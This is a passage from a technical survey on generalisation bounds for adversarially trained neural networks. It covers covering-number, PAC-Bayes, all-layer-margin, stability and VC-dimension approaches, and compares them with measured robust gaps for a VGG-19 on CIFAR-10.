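This bound has the same form as the attack-free bound of Bartlett and colleagues, with $\tilde B$ in place of $B$ and $a_j$ in place of $b_j$. Xiao and colleagues conclude that standard and robust generalisation have nearly the same complexity.

The proceedings version states the theorem and leaves the proof to a longer version. That proof uses a new quantity, the uniform covering number. For every network and every perturbed input, the cover must contain a network close to the original at that input. The covering network can depend on the input.

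This may be circular. To compare two worst-case losses, we need the networks to be close at their intermediate adversarial example, which depends on both networks. So choosing the covering network requires an input that we can find only after we have chosen that network.

The definition alone does not resolve this. Suppose the perturbation set contains two inputs, and a network has loss 0 at both. The cover contains one network with losses 0 and 1, and another with losses 1 and 0. At each input, one of the covering networks matches the original network's loss exactly. But the original network's worst-case loss is 0, and both covering networks have a worst-case loss of 1. The intermediate example for the original and the first covering network is the second input, where their losses differ. For the original and the second covering network, it is the first input.

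A valid proof therefore needs a further step that fixes one covering network for the whole perturbation set. This objection comes from examining the written proof, not from a published correction or reply, and it does not show that the theorem is false.

### Choosing the cover before the input

A bound of the stated form follows from a cover that depends only on the weights. One can build this cover by applying Maurey's lemma to each weight matrix instead of to its product with the data.

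A matrix whose entries have absolute values adding up to at most $a_j$ is a weighted average of matrices with a single non-zero entry of $\pm a_j$. If no layer has more than h inputs or outputs, there are at most $2h^2$ such matrices. By Maurey's lemma, the mean of some list of k of them is within $a_j/\sqrt k$ of $W_j$ in Frobenius norm. To keep the covering matrices within the norm limits, we replace each one by a nearby member of the class, which at most doubles the error. Leaving out the rounding of k, precision $\eta_j$ therefore requires

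$$\log N\;\le\;\frac{4a_j^2}{\eta_j^2}\log(2h^2).$$

The Frobenius distance limits the error at every input of a given length, so it doesn't matter which input the attacker chooses. Replacing the layers one at a time, as before, changes the logits at any perturbed input by at most $\tilde BP\sum_j\eta_j/s_j$. With the best division of the error among the layers, the worst-case losses have a cover with

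$$\log N(\zeta)\;\le\;\frac{4L^2\tilde B^2P^2}{\zeta^2}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{l}\Big(\frac{a_j}{s_j}\Big)^{2/3}\Big)^3\log(2h^2).$$

Dudley's integral then gives the 2024 bound, up to constants and logarithms.

The new bound uses $a_j$ where the attack-free bound uses $b_j$, and $a_j$ can be larger by a factor of the square root of the number of inputs to the layer. This happens when every unit spreads its weight evenly over its inputs. If each unit has only one non-zero weight, the two norms are equal. In the two-layer example, with $b_1=b_2=2$, an $\ell_2$ attack of radius 0.1 and a loss precision of 0.1, the new cover has a log size of 1.8 million if $a_1=a_2=2$, compared with 5.2 million for the weight cover. If the weights are spread evenly, the new cover's log size rises to 1.8 billion. The dimension therefore does not appear explicitly in the formula, but for dense networks the bound still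 depends on it through $a_j$.

If only $b_j$ is bounded, the size of a cover of this kind must depend on the dimension. Consider a single unit with $d$ weights and Euclidean norm at most $b$. An $\ell_2$ attacker of radius $\varepsilon$ can make the scores from two weight vectors differ by at least $\varepsilon$ times the distance between the vectors. A cover accurate to $\zeta$ at every perturbed input therefore needs at least $(b\varepsilon/\zeta)^d$ elements. A cover of the worst-case losses alone may need fewer. For linear classifiers, a short grid of values for $\varepsilon$ times the norm of the weights was enough, but no comparable shortcut is known for deep networks.

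Other recent work also uses covers that hold at all inputs. *Does Order Matter* fixes a cover in advance and uses pairs of functions from it to cover worst-case squared losses in regression. Using pairs at most doubles the log of the cover's size at the precision needed. But the underlying class contains all functions with a given Lipschitz constant, so this log size can still grow exponentially with the input dimension.

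Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, ask how much smaller a weight cover can be if it counts each function only once. Swapping two hidden units in a ReLU network leaves the function unchanged, as does multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10. For networks with S parameters and H hidden units, accounting for this rescaling reduces the exponent of the covering number from S to S − H, and accounting for permutations divides the covering number by the number of orderings of the units.

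The saving is small. A network with 1,000 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and one output has 1,002,001 parameters including biases. Rescaling removes 1,000 of these, and permutations subtract log(1000!), or about 5,900, from a log size in the millions.

Deng and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, which shows that the exponent S − H cannot be improved for a fixed architecture with at least two units per hidden layer. At sufficiently fine precision, almost every parameter therefore adds to the size of a cover that is accurate at all inputs. Norm-based covers such as the one above can be smaller only at coarser precision. Deng and colleagues note that covers of this kind also apply to adversarial training.

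The June 2026 journal paper by Xiao and colleagues shares two authors with the 2024 conference paper but keeps the width factor. Xiao and colleagues describe their bound's dependence on width as comparable to that of the attack-free bound, because the norm ratios in the attack-free bound can also contribute a factor of h. They submitted the manuscript in April 2023, before the conference paper appeared, and revised it in May 2026. They call their bound the first for the adversarial Rademacher complexity of deep networks and cite neither the 2024 paper nor Mustafa and colleagues.

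### A lower bound for deep networks

To find out how much of the upper bound is necessary, Xiao and colleagues consider networks that compute linear functions. The activation is the identity, the first weight matrix has one non-zero row $w$ with norm at most $M_1$, and each later matrix has a single non-zero entry $M_j$ in its top left corner. These networks output $M_l\cdots M_2\,w\cdot x$, so they include every linear classifier with norm at most $\prod_jM_j$. The full class of networks is at least as complex as this subset, so the lower bound for linear classifiers applies to it too. On a suitable dataset, the complexity of the worst-case scores is therefore at least proportional to $(B+\varepsilon)\prod_jM_j/\sqrt n$.

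A similar construction works for ReLU networks and gives an explicit constant. Suppose every training input is the same vector x of length B, with a positive label, and the attack has $\ell_2$ radius ε. Let w point in the direction of x, and let the last layer's weight be either $M_l$ or $-M_l$. With the negative sign, the attacker can lower the score to $-(B+\varepsilon)\prod_jM_j$. With the positive sign, it can lower the score to $(B-\varepsilon)\prod_jM_j$, or to zero if ε is larger than B. Choosing the negative sign when tails outnumber heads and the positive sign otherwise gives

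$$\tilde{\mathfrak R}\;\ge\;\frac{(B+\varepsilon)\prod_jM_j}{2\sqrt{2n}}.$$

So for Frobenius limits, any upper bound on the complexity of the scores must include the product of norms. But the lower bound contains neither width nor depth, and for a two-class version of the earlier ten-layer network, the published upper bound is about 400,000 times as large. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir need only a factor of √l without an attacker, so the width is unnecessary in that case. Whether it is necessary under attack is an open question.

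The lower bound is also weak evidence about real robust gaps, because it uses a dataset in which all inputs are identical and concerns scores before a bounded loss is applied. The complexity of a loss between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 1/2, however large the norms are.

### How the bounds compare

The table shows how each complexity bound depends on the size of the problem. The bounds are for $\ell_2$ attacks, except the one from Yin and colleagues, who treat only $\ell_\infty$. Every bound is also proportional to 1/√n up to logarithms, and all except the last are proportional to a product of layer norms.

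| Bound | Width h | Depth l | Dimension d | Classes K | Margin γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartlett and colleagues, no attacker | log, and in $b_j$ | $l^{3/2}$ | log | log | 1/γ |
| Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir, no attacker | none | √l | none | two classes | 1/γ |
| Khim and Loh, attack surrogate | none | √l | none | K | 1/γ |
| Yin and colleagues, attack surrogate | log, and in the norms | one hidden layer | log, and in the norms | log, and in the norms | 1/γ |
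| Awasthi and colleagues | √h | one hidden layer | √d | two classes | 1/γ |
| Mustafa and colleagues | log, and in $b_j$ | $l^{3/2}$ | √d | log | $\sqrt{\log(1/\gamma)}/\gamma$ |
| Xiao and colleagues, 2024 | log, and in $a_j$ | $l^{3/2}$ | log, and in $a_1$ | log, and in $a_l$ | 1/γ |
| Xiao and colleagues, 2026 | h | √(l log l) | √d | √K | 1/γ |
| The 2026 weight cover with the loss capped at 1 | h | √l, and in the log of the norms | √d | √K | √log(1/γ) |

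In the depth column, we assume that the ratios $b_j/s_j$ and $a_j/s_j$ stay constant as layers are added. The bounds in the last two rows depend on d and K through the number of weights in the first and last layers. An $\ell_\infty$ attack can multiply the bounds for deep networks by another factor of up to √d.

The columns also use different norms, so a shorter formula does not always give a smaller bound. In a deep network whose weight matrices are all square and orthogonal, the Frobenius product in the 2026 bound grows as $h^{l/2}$, while the spectral product in the 2024 bound stays at 1. However, each $a_j$ in the 2024 bound lies between $h$ and $h^{3/2}$.

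A small experiment in *Concave Certificates* (2026) suggests that the gap between training and test accuracy does not follow the explicit factors in these bounds. The experiment used adversarial training of convolutional networks on 1,000 MNIST images, with ten runs per setting. Increasing the width, or the depth from two layers to six, did not make the gap grow sharply. The gap was larger for images with 196 pixels than for those with more, the opposite of what Yin and colleagues found for linear classifiers. Changing the image size can also change how strong an attack is relative to the image, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of dimension.

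## Do other proof techniques give tighter guarantees?

All the bounds so far come from counting the networks in a class. Four other approaches avoid counting or count something else. One has produced bounds on robust error below 100% for image classifiers, but only for networks with random weights.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

A PAC-Bayes bound concerns a classifier whose weights are random. Before seeing the data, we choose a prior distribution over the weights. After training, we choose a second distribution, the posterior, usually by adding Gaussian noise u to the trained weights w. With probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior satisfies

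$$\mathbb E_u[\text{risk}]\;\le\;\mathbb E_u[\text{training risk}]+2\sqrt{\frac{2\big(\mathrm{KL}+\log(2n/\delta)\big)}{n-1}}.$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the posterior is from the prior. If the posterior and prior are Gaussian with means $w$ and $w_0$ and the same standard deviation σ, it equals $\|w-w_0\|^2/(2\sigma^2)$.

Apart from small terms, this is twice the bound from Massart's lemma with KL in place of log N. On 50,000 examples, KL must therefore stay below the same limit as log N, about 6,250. But log N depends on the whole class, while KL depends on one trained network and is small if that network still works when its weights are very noisy.

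Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro used this to bound the error of an ordinary network without noise. They add so little noise that, with probability at least 1/2, it changes no margin by more than a fixed fraction of γ. Any example that the original network misclassifies then has a small margin on at least half of the noisy networks.

Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018) extended this to attacks by comparing the original and noisy networks' outputs, each at its own attacked input. To keep these inputs close together, they assumed that the gradient of the loss with respect to the input has size at least κ everywhere near the data, the same kind of assumption that Gao and Wang made. For a one-step attack, their bound contains the factor 1 + C inside the square root, where

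$$C=\frac{\varepsilon}{\kappa}\,P\sum_{i=1}^{l}\prod_{j=1}^{i}s_j .$$

With ten layers of spectral norm 2 and ε = κ = 0.1, C is about 2.1 million. *S2O* (2026), which builds a training method on PAC-Bayes theory, also notes that this term makes the bound much looser.

*PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Xiao, Sun and Luo, 2023) removes both the assumption and the extra factor. It compares the two networks' worst-case margins instead of their outputs, so the networks can be compared at a single intermediate adversarial example whose norm is at most B + ε.

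The rest of the proof chooses the noise level. Rescaling the layers of a ReLU network lets us assume that they all have the same spectral norm s. Up to a logarithm, a random h × h matrix with standard deviation σ has spectral norm σ√h. Noise in all l layers therefore changes a margin by at most about $l\,(B+\varepsilon)P\,\sigma\sqrt h/s$. Keeping this below γ determines σ, and substituting σ into the formula for KL gives

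$$\text{robust error}\;\le\;\hat R_\gamma(f)+\tilde O\left(\frac{(B+\varepsilon)\,P\,l\sqrt h}{\gamma\sqrt n}\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{l}\frac{\|W_j\|_F^2}{s_j^2}}\right).$$

Here $\hat R_\gamma(f)$ is the fraction of training examples whose margin an $\ell_2$ attacker can push down to γ or below. For other attacks, B + ε needs the same conversion factor as before. The proof also works for ResNets and for attacks outside $\ell_p$ balls, provided the attacked inputs have bounded length.

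For orthogonal layers, the bound grows as $l^{3/2}h$, like the attack-free bound of Bartlett and colleagues. It is smaller than the 2024 covering bound by a factor of √h when every unit spreads its weight evenly over its inputs.

The product of spectral norms remains, however, and Xiao, Sun and Luo report that it exceeds $10^9$ for VGG networks on CIFAR-10. They conclude that the extra terms in earlier robust bounds came from the proofs and do not explain why robust gaps are larger than ordinary ones. Removing the terms shows that the bounds can be proved without them, but two upper bounds can have the same form even if the gaps they bound behave differently.

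### Keeping the weights random

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks* (Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues, 2024) bounds the robust error of the random classifier itself, so it does not need to limit the noise to protect the margins. It handles the attacker's maximum with randomised smoothing. A smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to the input many times and returns the most frequent prediction. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma_x$ and the most frequent class has probability $p$, no $\ell_2$ perturbation shorter than $\sigma_x\Phi^{-1}(p)$ can change the prediction, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For $\sigma_x=0.25$ and $p=0.9$, this radius is 0.32.

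Their training loss is 1 if the smoothed prediction is wrong or its certified radius is too small, and 0 otherwise. This loss is never below the true worst-case error, and sampling gives a reliable upper estimate of it. They then use a sharper form of the PAC-Bayes theorem. It bounds the robust error by the largest p for which

$$q\log\frac qp+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}+\log(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{n},$$

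where q is the average training loss. For q = 0.3, KL = 2,000, n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.44. The square-root version above would give 0.87.

Smoothing also counteracts a drawback of random weights. Against a linear classifier, an $\ell_2$ attack lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₂, and noise makes w longer. If w has length 1 and 784 entries, adding noise of standard deviation 0.1 to each entry roughly triples the length of w, and therefore the effect of the attack, while the average clean score stays the same.

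Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues used this method to obtain the first non-vacuous robust bounds for neural networks, using convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 under $\ell_2$ attacks. The guarantee covers smoothed networks with weights drawn from a posterior trained to make the bound small, but not an ordinary adversarially trained network.

The guarantee also depends on the choice of attack. *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness* (Viallard, Vidot and colleagues, 2021) uses either the average loss over random perturbations or the largest loss among several of them. Either can be much smaller than the loss under the worst perturbation in the ball.

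### The all-layer margin

The product of norms enters the earlier bounds because a small change in the first layer can grow in every later layer. Wei and Ma (2021), in *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification*, avoid it by changing the definition of the margin. They perturb the output of every layer at once:

$$h_1=f_1(x)+\delta_1\|x\|,\qquad h_i=f_i(h_{i-1})+\delta_i\|h_{i-1}\| .$$

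The all-layer margin $m_F(x,y)$ is the smallest value of $\sqrt{\sum_i\|\delta_i\|^2}$ for which perturbing each layer i by $\delta_i$ makes the network misclassify x. Suppose each layer doubles a single number and the sign of the output is the prediction. The perturbed layer i multiplies its input by $2+\delta_i$, so changing a positive output to zero requires $\delta_i=-2$ in some layer. The all-layer margin is therefore 2 at any depth, although the output and the product of norms both double with every added layer.

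Now replace each layer $f_i$ by a nearby layer $\hat f_i$. A perturbation in layer i can cancel the difference before it reaches layer i + 1, so nothing grows, and

$$|m_F(x,y)-m_{\hat F}(x,y)|\;\le\;\sqrt{\sum_i\|f_i-\hat f_i\|^2_{\mathrm{op}}},$$

where the operator norm on the right is the largest ratio of the difference in output to the length of the input. If layer i has a cover with log size $C_i^2/\zeta^2$, the all-layer margins have one with log size $(\sum_iC_i)^2/\zeta^2$. The complexities of the layers add up, with no product of norms. For networks with no training errors, this gives

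$$\text{error}\;\lesssim\;\frac{\sum_iC_i}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac1{m_F(x_j,y_j)^2}}\;\log^2n+\text{smaller terms}.$$

The effect of later layers is now inside $m_F$, where it depends on the data. To first order, layer i's contribution to $1/m_F$ is the length of its input vector, times the network's sensitivity to a change in the layer's output, divided by the ordinary margin. In the worst case, the product of the first two factors is $BP/s_i$, as before. With B = 1 and ten layers of norm 2, this product is 512, but if each layer stretches the actual signals and errors by a factor of only 1.1, it is about 2.4.

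For the robust version, Wei and Ma take the smallest all-layer margin over the perturbation set. This minimum changes no faster with the weights than the margin at a single input, so the proof carries over. Let $\kappa_i(x)$ be the largest sensitivity term for layer i at any allowed perturbation of x, including corrections to the first-order approximation. One case of their theorem is

$$\text{robust error}\;\lesssim\;\frac{\log^2n}{\sqrt n}\left(\sum_i\Big(\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n\kappa_i(x_j)^2\Big)^{1/3}a_i^{2/3}\right)^{3/2}+\text{smaller terms}.$$

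Here $a_i$ is, up to a logarithm, the smaller of √h times the layer's Frobenius norm and the sum of its absolute weights. Both norms can instead measure the layer's distance from a reference matrix fixed in advance. Other versions of the bound shrink almost as fast as 1/n, but they depend more heavily on the examples with the largest $\kappa_i$.

This does not contradict the lower bound in the previous section, which concerns the complexity of the scores. The theorem requires a smooth activation and zero robust training error. If an attacker can cause even one training image to be misclassified, that image's all-layer margin is zero and the average of $1/m_F^2$ is infinite. The $\kappa_i$ also involve a maximum over the perturbation set, and attacks can only give a lower bound on that maximum.

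Wei and Ma's experiments test a training method that perturbs hidden layers as well as inputs. On CIFAR-10, it reduced a large ResNet's error under a 50-step PGD attack from 45.5% to 42.4%. Each figure is the best result during a single training run. The idea is therefore useful in training, but the experiments do not test the bound's numerical value, and Wei and Ma report no non-vacuous guarantee.

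### Algorithmic stability

A stability bound is specific to a training algorithm and covers only the networks that the algorithm can return. If replacing one training example and retraining changes the loss on any input by at most ρ on average, the expected generalisation gap is at most ρ.

For gradient descent on a smooth loss, the two runs stay close. They usually process the same example, so their gradients differ only in proportion to the distance between their weights. The replaced example appears in about one step in n, which gives the factor 1/n.

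The worst-case loss is not smooth, because its gradient jumps when the worst perturbation changes. With one weight w, a positive label and an input x, the worst-case margin is wx − ε|w|, which has slope x + ε when w < 0 and x − ε when w > 0. Two training runs on either side of zero can be arbitrarily close, yet a step of size τ moves them by amounts that differ by 2ετ. *PRBench* (2025) gives the general inequality for one step, which adds a constant to the usual growth in distance between the runs. These constants accumulate even when the runs process identical examples, so the resulting bounds do not vanish as n grows.

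*Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (Hosseini, Cao and Sayed, 2025) studies training spread over a network of computers. For convex losses, it proves a bound that grows with the attack radius and the number of steps, and its logistic regression experiments agree with this prediction.

Tian and Mao (2025), in *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training*, obtain a rate of 1/n without assuming convexity. They measure an attack's *expansiveness*, which is how far the perturbed input can move relative to a change in the weights. Let $q_\pi$ be the expansiveness of the attack used in training and $q_J$ that of the attack used in evaluation. If $q_J$ stays bounded however small the change in the weights, then after T steps

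$$\text{expected gap}\;\le\;(L_xq_J+L_w)\,\frac{2L_w}{n\beta}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\Big(2+\frac{q_\pi\Gamma}{\beta}\Big)^t .$$

$L_x$ and $L_w$ are the ordinary loss's Lipschitz constants in the input and the weights, respectively. Γ bounds how fast the loss's gradient with respect to the weights changes with the input, and β bounds how fast that gradient changes with the weights.

The rate holds only for a fixed number of steps, T. The sum is at least $2^{T+1}-1$, so it exceeds 50,000 after 15 steps. One pass through CIFAR-10, one image at a time, takes 50,000 steps. The bound does not grow with T if the loss is strongly convex and the training attack has low expansiveness, but deep networks do not have convex losses. Tian and Mao do not report a non-vacuous value for the bound.

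Standard PGD moves each pixel according to the sign of its gradient, so an arbitrarily small change in the weights can move the attacked input a fixed distance. If we evaluate with PGD, the bound tends to a constant proportional to $\varepsilon\sqrt d$. Using the exact worst-case loss instead would remove that constant, because we could compare the two networks at an intermediate adversarial example. Jumps in the training attack would still matter, because they affect the weights.

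Tian and Mao use expansiveness to explain *robust overfitting*, in which the error on attacked test images rises while the error on attacked training images keeps falling. They replaced the sign function in PGD with tanh(ax), which is smoother for small a. At a = 100,000, test error rose after the first cut in the learning rate, halfway through training. At a = 10, test error did not rise after the cut, and the gap between test and training error was smaller.

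But the smoother attack is also weaker. Networks trained with it remained vulnerable to standard PGD even on their training images, so part of the smaller gap may come from an easier training task. The experiment is consistent with the explanation, but it doesn't separate the effect of expansiveness from that of attack strength. Tian and Mao acknowledge that an upper bound may not be enough to explain poor generalisation.

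### Classes that need a predictor from outside

The VC dimension V of a class of two-class predictors is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every pattern of labels. Without an attacker, a finite V is enough for learning, because with enough data every predictor's training error is close to its true error. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) shows that this guarantee fails for robust error even when V = 1.

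Their construction starts with 3m inputs whose perturbation sets do not overlap. For every choice of m of these inputs, the class contains one predictor that answers "negative" at a single point in each chosen perturbation set and "positive" everywhere else. No two predictors answer "negative" at the same point, so no two points can receive all four label patterns and V is at most 1. The robust losses, however, can form a huge number of patterns.

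Now suppose the data are all positive and drawn uniformly from 2m of the inputs, chosen so that one predictor in the class is robust on all of them. A learner with m examples has seen at most half of these inputs. Any predictor it picks from the class is vulnerable on m inputs, and the learner cannot tell which of the unseen inputs are outside the chosen 2m. Averaged over the possible choices of the 2m inputs, the predictor's robust error is at least 1/4, although its robust training error may be zero. Combining such classes for every m gives a single class with V = 1 that no *proper* learner, meaning one that must return a member of the class, can robustly learn from any amount of data.

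An *improper* learner may return a predictor outside the class. In the finite construction, a majority vote of any three predictors predicts "positive" everywhere and is perfectly robust. Montasser and colleagues prove that every class with finite V is robustly learnable by an improper learner, though their method may need a number of examples exponential in V.

So no bound that holds for a whole class can guarantee a small robust gap from V alone. The bounds for norm-limited networks are consistent with this, because their proofs use the fact that similar weights give similar scores at every input. A large gap for the worst member of a class does not necessarily mean there is too little data, since a different way of combining predictors may do well on the same sample.

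Two papers show that robust learning needs only the same order of examples as ordinary learning. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, trains many predictors on random resamples of the data and takes a majority vote. If some member of the class has zero robust error, the vote's robust error is at most a constant times (V + log(1/δ))/n. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, instead form each resample by keeping each example with probability 1/2. They also prove an optimal bound for the case where no member has zero robust error.

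A vote helps because the attacker has to find one point that fools at least half of the predictors at once. Hanneke and Shaeiri turn this into a short proof. Suppose the vote fails on q training examples when we leave them out, and for each one fix a perturbed point where it fails. Every predictor trained with such an example gets its point right, and at least half of those trained without it get it wrong. A predictor that gets many of these points wrong must therefore have been trained without any of the corresponding examples, which is rare for any particular set of examples. But a class of VC dimension V can produce only about $(eq/V)^V$ patterns of errors on q points, so some pattern with many errors must be common. Both can hold only if q is at most 60V.

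The vote's expected robust error is then at most about 60V/n. With 50,000 examples, this bound is below 1 only if V is below 833. The VC dimension of a deep network is typically at least of the order of its number of weights, so this bound is vacuous too. The method also assumes that we can minimise robust training error exactly. Montasser proves that, for some classes, learners limited to such minimisations need a number of them that is exponential in V, however much data they have. Neither paper tests the method on neural networks, and Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether voting would reduce robust overfitting in practice.

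| Approach | Main conditions | What it bounds | What remains in the bound | Non-vacuous value for a realistic network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAC-Bayes, fixed weights | ReLU network or similar | Robust error of the trained network | Product of spectral norms, width, depth | No, above $10^9$ for VGG |
| PAC-Bayes, random weights | Smoothed inputs, $\ell_2$ attack | Average robust error over random weights | KL divergence from the prior | Yes, on MNIST and CIFAR-10 |
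| All-layer margin | Zero robust training error, smooth activation | Robust error of the trained network | Layer norms, worst local sensitivity | None reported |
| Stability | Smooth ordinary loss | Expected gap of one training algorithm | Number of steps, expansiveness | None reported |
| VC dimension | Exact minimisation of robust training error | Robust error of a majority vote | VC dimension | None reported |

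### Lower bounds from the law of robustness

The approaches above all give upper bounds. Work on the law of robustness concerns when a robust gap is unavoidable. Bubeck and Sellke proved that, for a broad family of data distributions, fitting noisy data with a function whose Lipschitz constant stays bounded takes at least about nd parameters, where n is the number of training examples and d is the input dimension. For CIFAR-10, nd is 154 million.

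*Does Order Matter* links this law to the robust gap for regression with squared loss. Let ν² be the variance of the noise in the labels, $\hat R_0$ the training loss without an attacker, and L the function's Lipschitz constant in its input. No function can have an expected loss below ν², with or without an attacker. On the training data, an $\ell_2$ attack of radius ε changes each prediction by at most Lε. Hence

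$$\text{robust gap}\;\ge\;\nu^2-\Big(\sqrt{\hat R_0}+L\varepsilon\Big)^2 .$$

With ν² = 0.25, $\hat R_0$ = 0.04, L = 1 and ε = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.16. At L = 3 the lower bound falls to zero, because the attack may then cause as much loss on the training data as the noise causes on new data. The result therefore applies to smooth functions that fit the noise. If the labels have little noise, as in a carefully labelled image collection, the result cannot explain a large gap.

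*Does Order Matter* then combines this inequality with an upper bound on complexity. A function with a small gap that fits the data below the noise level must have a large Lipschitz constant. Without an attacker, the required constant grows as $n^{1/d}$, which is only 1.004 for the 50,000 images and 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10. With an attacker and unlimited data, the required constant approaches $(\nu-\sqrt{\hat R_0})/\varepsilon$, or 3 in the example, the value at which the lower bound on the gap reaches zero. The paper contains no experiments and leaves the extension to cross-entropy and classification for future work.

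## How do the bounds compare with measured robustness?

Xiao and colleagues trained 88 networks to test their theory. Their results for VGG-19, a 19-layer image network, let us compare a measured robust gap with its theoretical bound.

### A VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10

The experiment used two VGG-19 networks, one trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and the other on attacked ones. Training ran for 200 epochs of stochastic gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.1 for the first 100 epochs, 0.01 for the next 50 and 0.001 for the last 50. Weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, was 0.0005. The attack was PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255, using 20 steps in training and 40 in testing.

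| | Conventional training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean training error | 0% | 0% |
| Clean test error | 10.45% | 26.34% |
| Training error under attack | 100% | 0.02% |
| Test error under attack | 100% | 58.92% |

The adversarially trained network correctly classifies nearly all attacked training images but misclassifies most attacked test images, so its robust gap is 58.9 percentage points. Its clean error is also 15.9 points higher than that of the conventional network, which is an unusually large increase. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 41 robust CIFAR-10 networks with conventionally trained networks of the same architecture. The robust networks' clean accuracy was 7.9 points lower on average and 15.8 points lower at most.

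### The size of the bound

The complexity bound is proportional to the product of the layers' Frobenius norms divided by the margin γ. Xiao and colleagues set γ to the margin that 95% of the attacked training images exceed. They state that the bounds for VGG networks on CIFAR-10 exceed $10^9$. In their plots, the ratio of norm product to margin is around $10^9$ for VGG-11, and the axis for VGG-19 runs from $10^{12}$ to $10^{15}$.

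They do not calculate the rest of the bound, but we can from their figures. Dividing $10^9$ by $\sqrt{50{,}000}$ gives about 4.5 million, before including the factors for width and input size. Reducing this term alone to below 1 would require more than $10^{18}$ training images. For VGG-19, whose ratio is at least $10^{12}$, it would require more than $10^{24}$.

The other factors depend on the number of weights, which is about 20 million in the usual CIFAR-10 version of VGG-19. In the theorem for fully connected networks, these factors multiply the ratio by about 110,000, including the division by √n, so the bound on the complexity is about $10^{17}$. A careful calculation for a convolutional network would give an even larger number, because a 3 × 3 filter uses each input value in up to nine overlapping patches, and a layer can therefore stretch its input by up to three times the Frobenius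 norm of its filters.

The complexity of a loss between 0 and 1 is at most 1/2, and the measurements also give a lower limit. At most 5% of the attacked training images have a margin below γ, so the training ramp loss is at most 0.05. The test ramp loss is at least 0.589, so the gap between them is at least 0.539. If PGD found nearly all the successful attacks on the training images, the generalisation theorem implies that the complexity of any class containing this network is at least about (0.539 − 0.018)/2 = 0.26.

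### Where the excess comes from

The table shows how the bound for VGG-19 changes as we remove sources of looseness, using a ratio of $10^{12}$.

| Calculation | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Published theorem | $10^{17}$ |
| Stopping Dudley's integral at 1/2, because the loss never exceeds 1 | 740 |
| The same, with the logarithm of the norms set to zero | 120 |
| Largest possible value for any class | 0.5 |
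| Smallest value consistent with the measured gap | 0.26 |

Most of the difference between $10^{17}$ and 740 comes from multiplying worst-case norms. A product of $10^{13}$ over 19 layers is an average factor of only 4.8 per layer. If each layer stretched real signals by half that much, the product would be $2^{19}$, or about 520,000, times smaller. Under the norm limits, VGG-19 could have a margin as large as about $8\times10^{14}$, but the margins Xiao and colleagues plot for it are below 10.

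The bound is still 120 when the norms contribute nothing, because it also depends on the number of weights. With 20 million weights and 50,000 images, there are 400 weights per image. The bound contains the square root of this number, 20, multiplied by the constant of 6 from Dudley's integral. The dependence on the number of weights is harder to remove than the norm product. Even in the version where the norms appear only in a logarithm, bringing the complexity of VGG-19 below 1/2 would take about 110 billion images.

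Using one Lipschitz constant for the whole loss loosens the bound much less. The ramp loss is flat above γ, so its slope is zero for 95% of the training images on the trained network, but the proof assumes the steepest slope for all of them. If the losses could change only on the other 5%, their root-mean-square change would be $\sqrt{0.05}$, or 0.22, times as large. The bound would then be about 4.5 times smaller, but this reduction isn't available to a bound that covers the whole class.

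Covering the whole class can raise the true complexity from 0.26 to at most 0.5. Any excess above 0.5 comes from the steps of the proof, not from any bad network in the class. But the increase to 0.5 is enough to make the bound vacuous. If the norm limits are loose enough for the class to fit every pattern of right and wrong answers on the attacked training images, its complexity is exactly 0.5, and a better proof cannot make the bound informative.

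### Can uniform convergence explain generalisation at all?

One response is to restrict the class to only the networks that training would return. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) argue in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* that even this may fail, though they studied training without an attacker.

They trained five-layer networks of width 1,024 on MNIST, one image at a time, until 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. As the number of training images n grew, the test error fell in proportion to $n^{-0.43}$. But the product of spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n, so the bound of Bartlett and colleagues and a similar PAC-Bayes bound grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$. With ten times as much data, the error was 2.7 times smaller and the bounds were almost five times larger. The bounds behaved better when training used larger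 batches.

They then constructed cases where every uniform convergence bound must fail. In a simplified version of their linear example, each input has a signal of length 0.2, whose direction depends on the label, and a million coordinates of random noise with a total length of about 5.7. Starting from zero weights, one step of gradient descent on 100 examples sets the weight vector to the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1.

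The signals add up to a weight of length 20, which contributes 20 × 0.2 = 4 to every margin. A new input's noise is almost perpendicular to the noise in the weights, so the input's margin stays close to 4 and the classifier is nearly always right. For a training input, the weights contain that input's noise, which adds $5.7^2\approx32$ to the margin and brings it to 36.

If we reverse the noise in every training input and keep the signals and labels, the margins become 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets the whole reversed sample wrong. The reversed sample was just as likely as the original, because the noise is symmetric. So for almost any sample we draw, gradient descent could have returned, from another sample, a classifier that is right on nearly all new data and wrong on every example in ours. A bound that covers all the classifiers gradient descent might return has to cover this one,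 so it cannot be much below 1.

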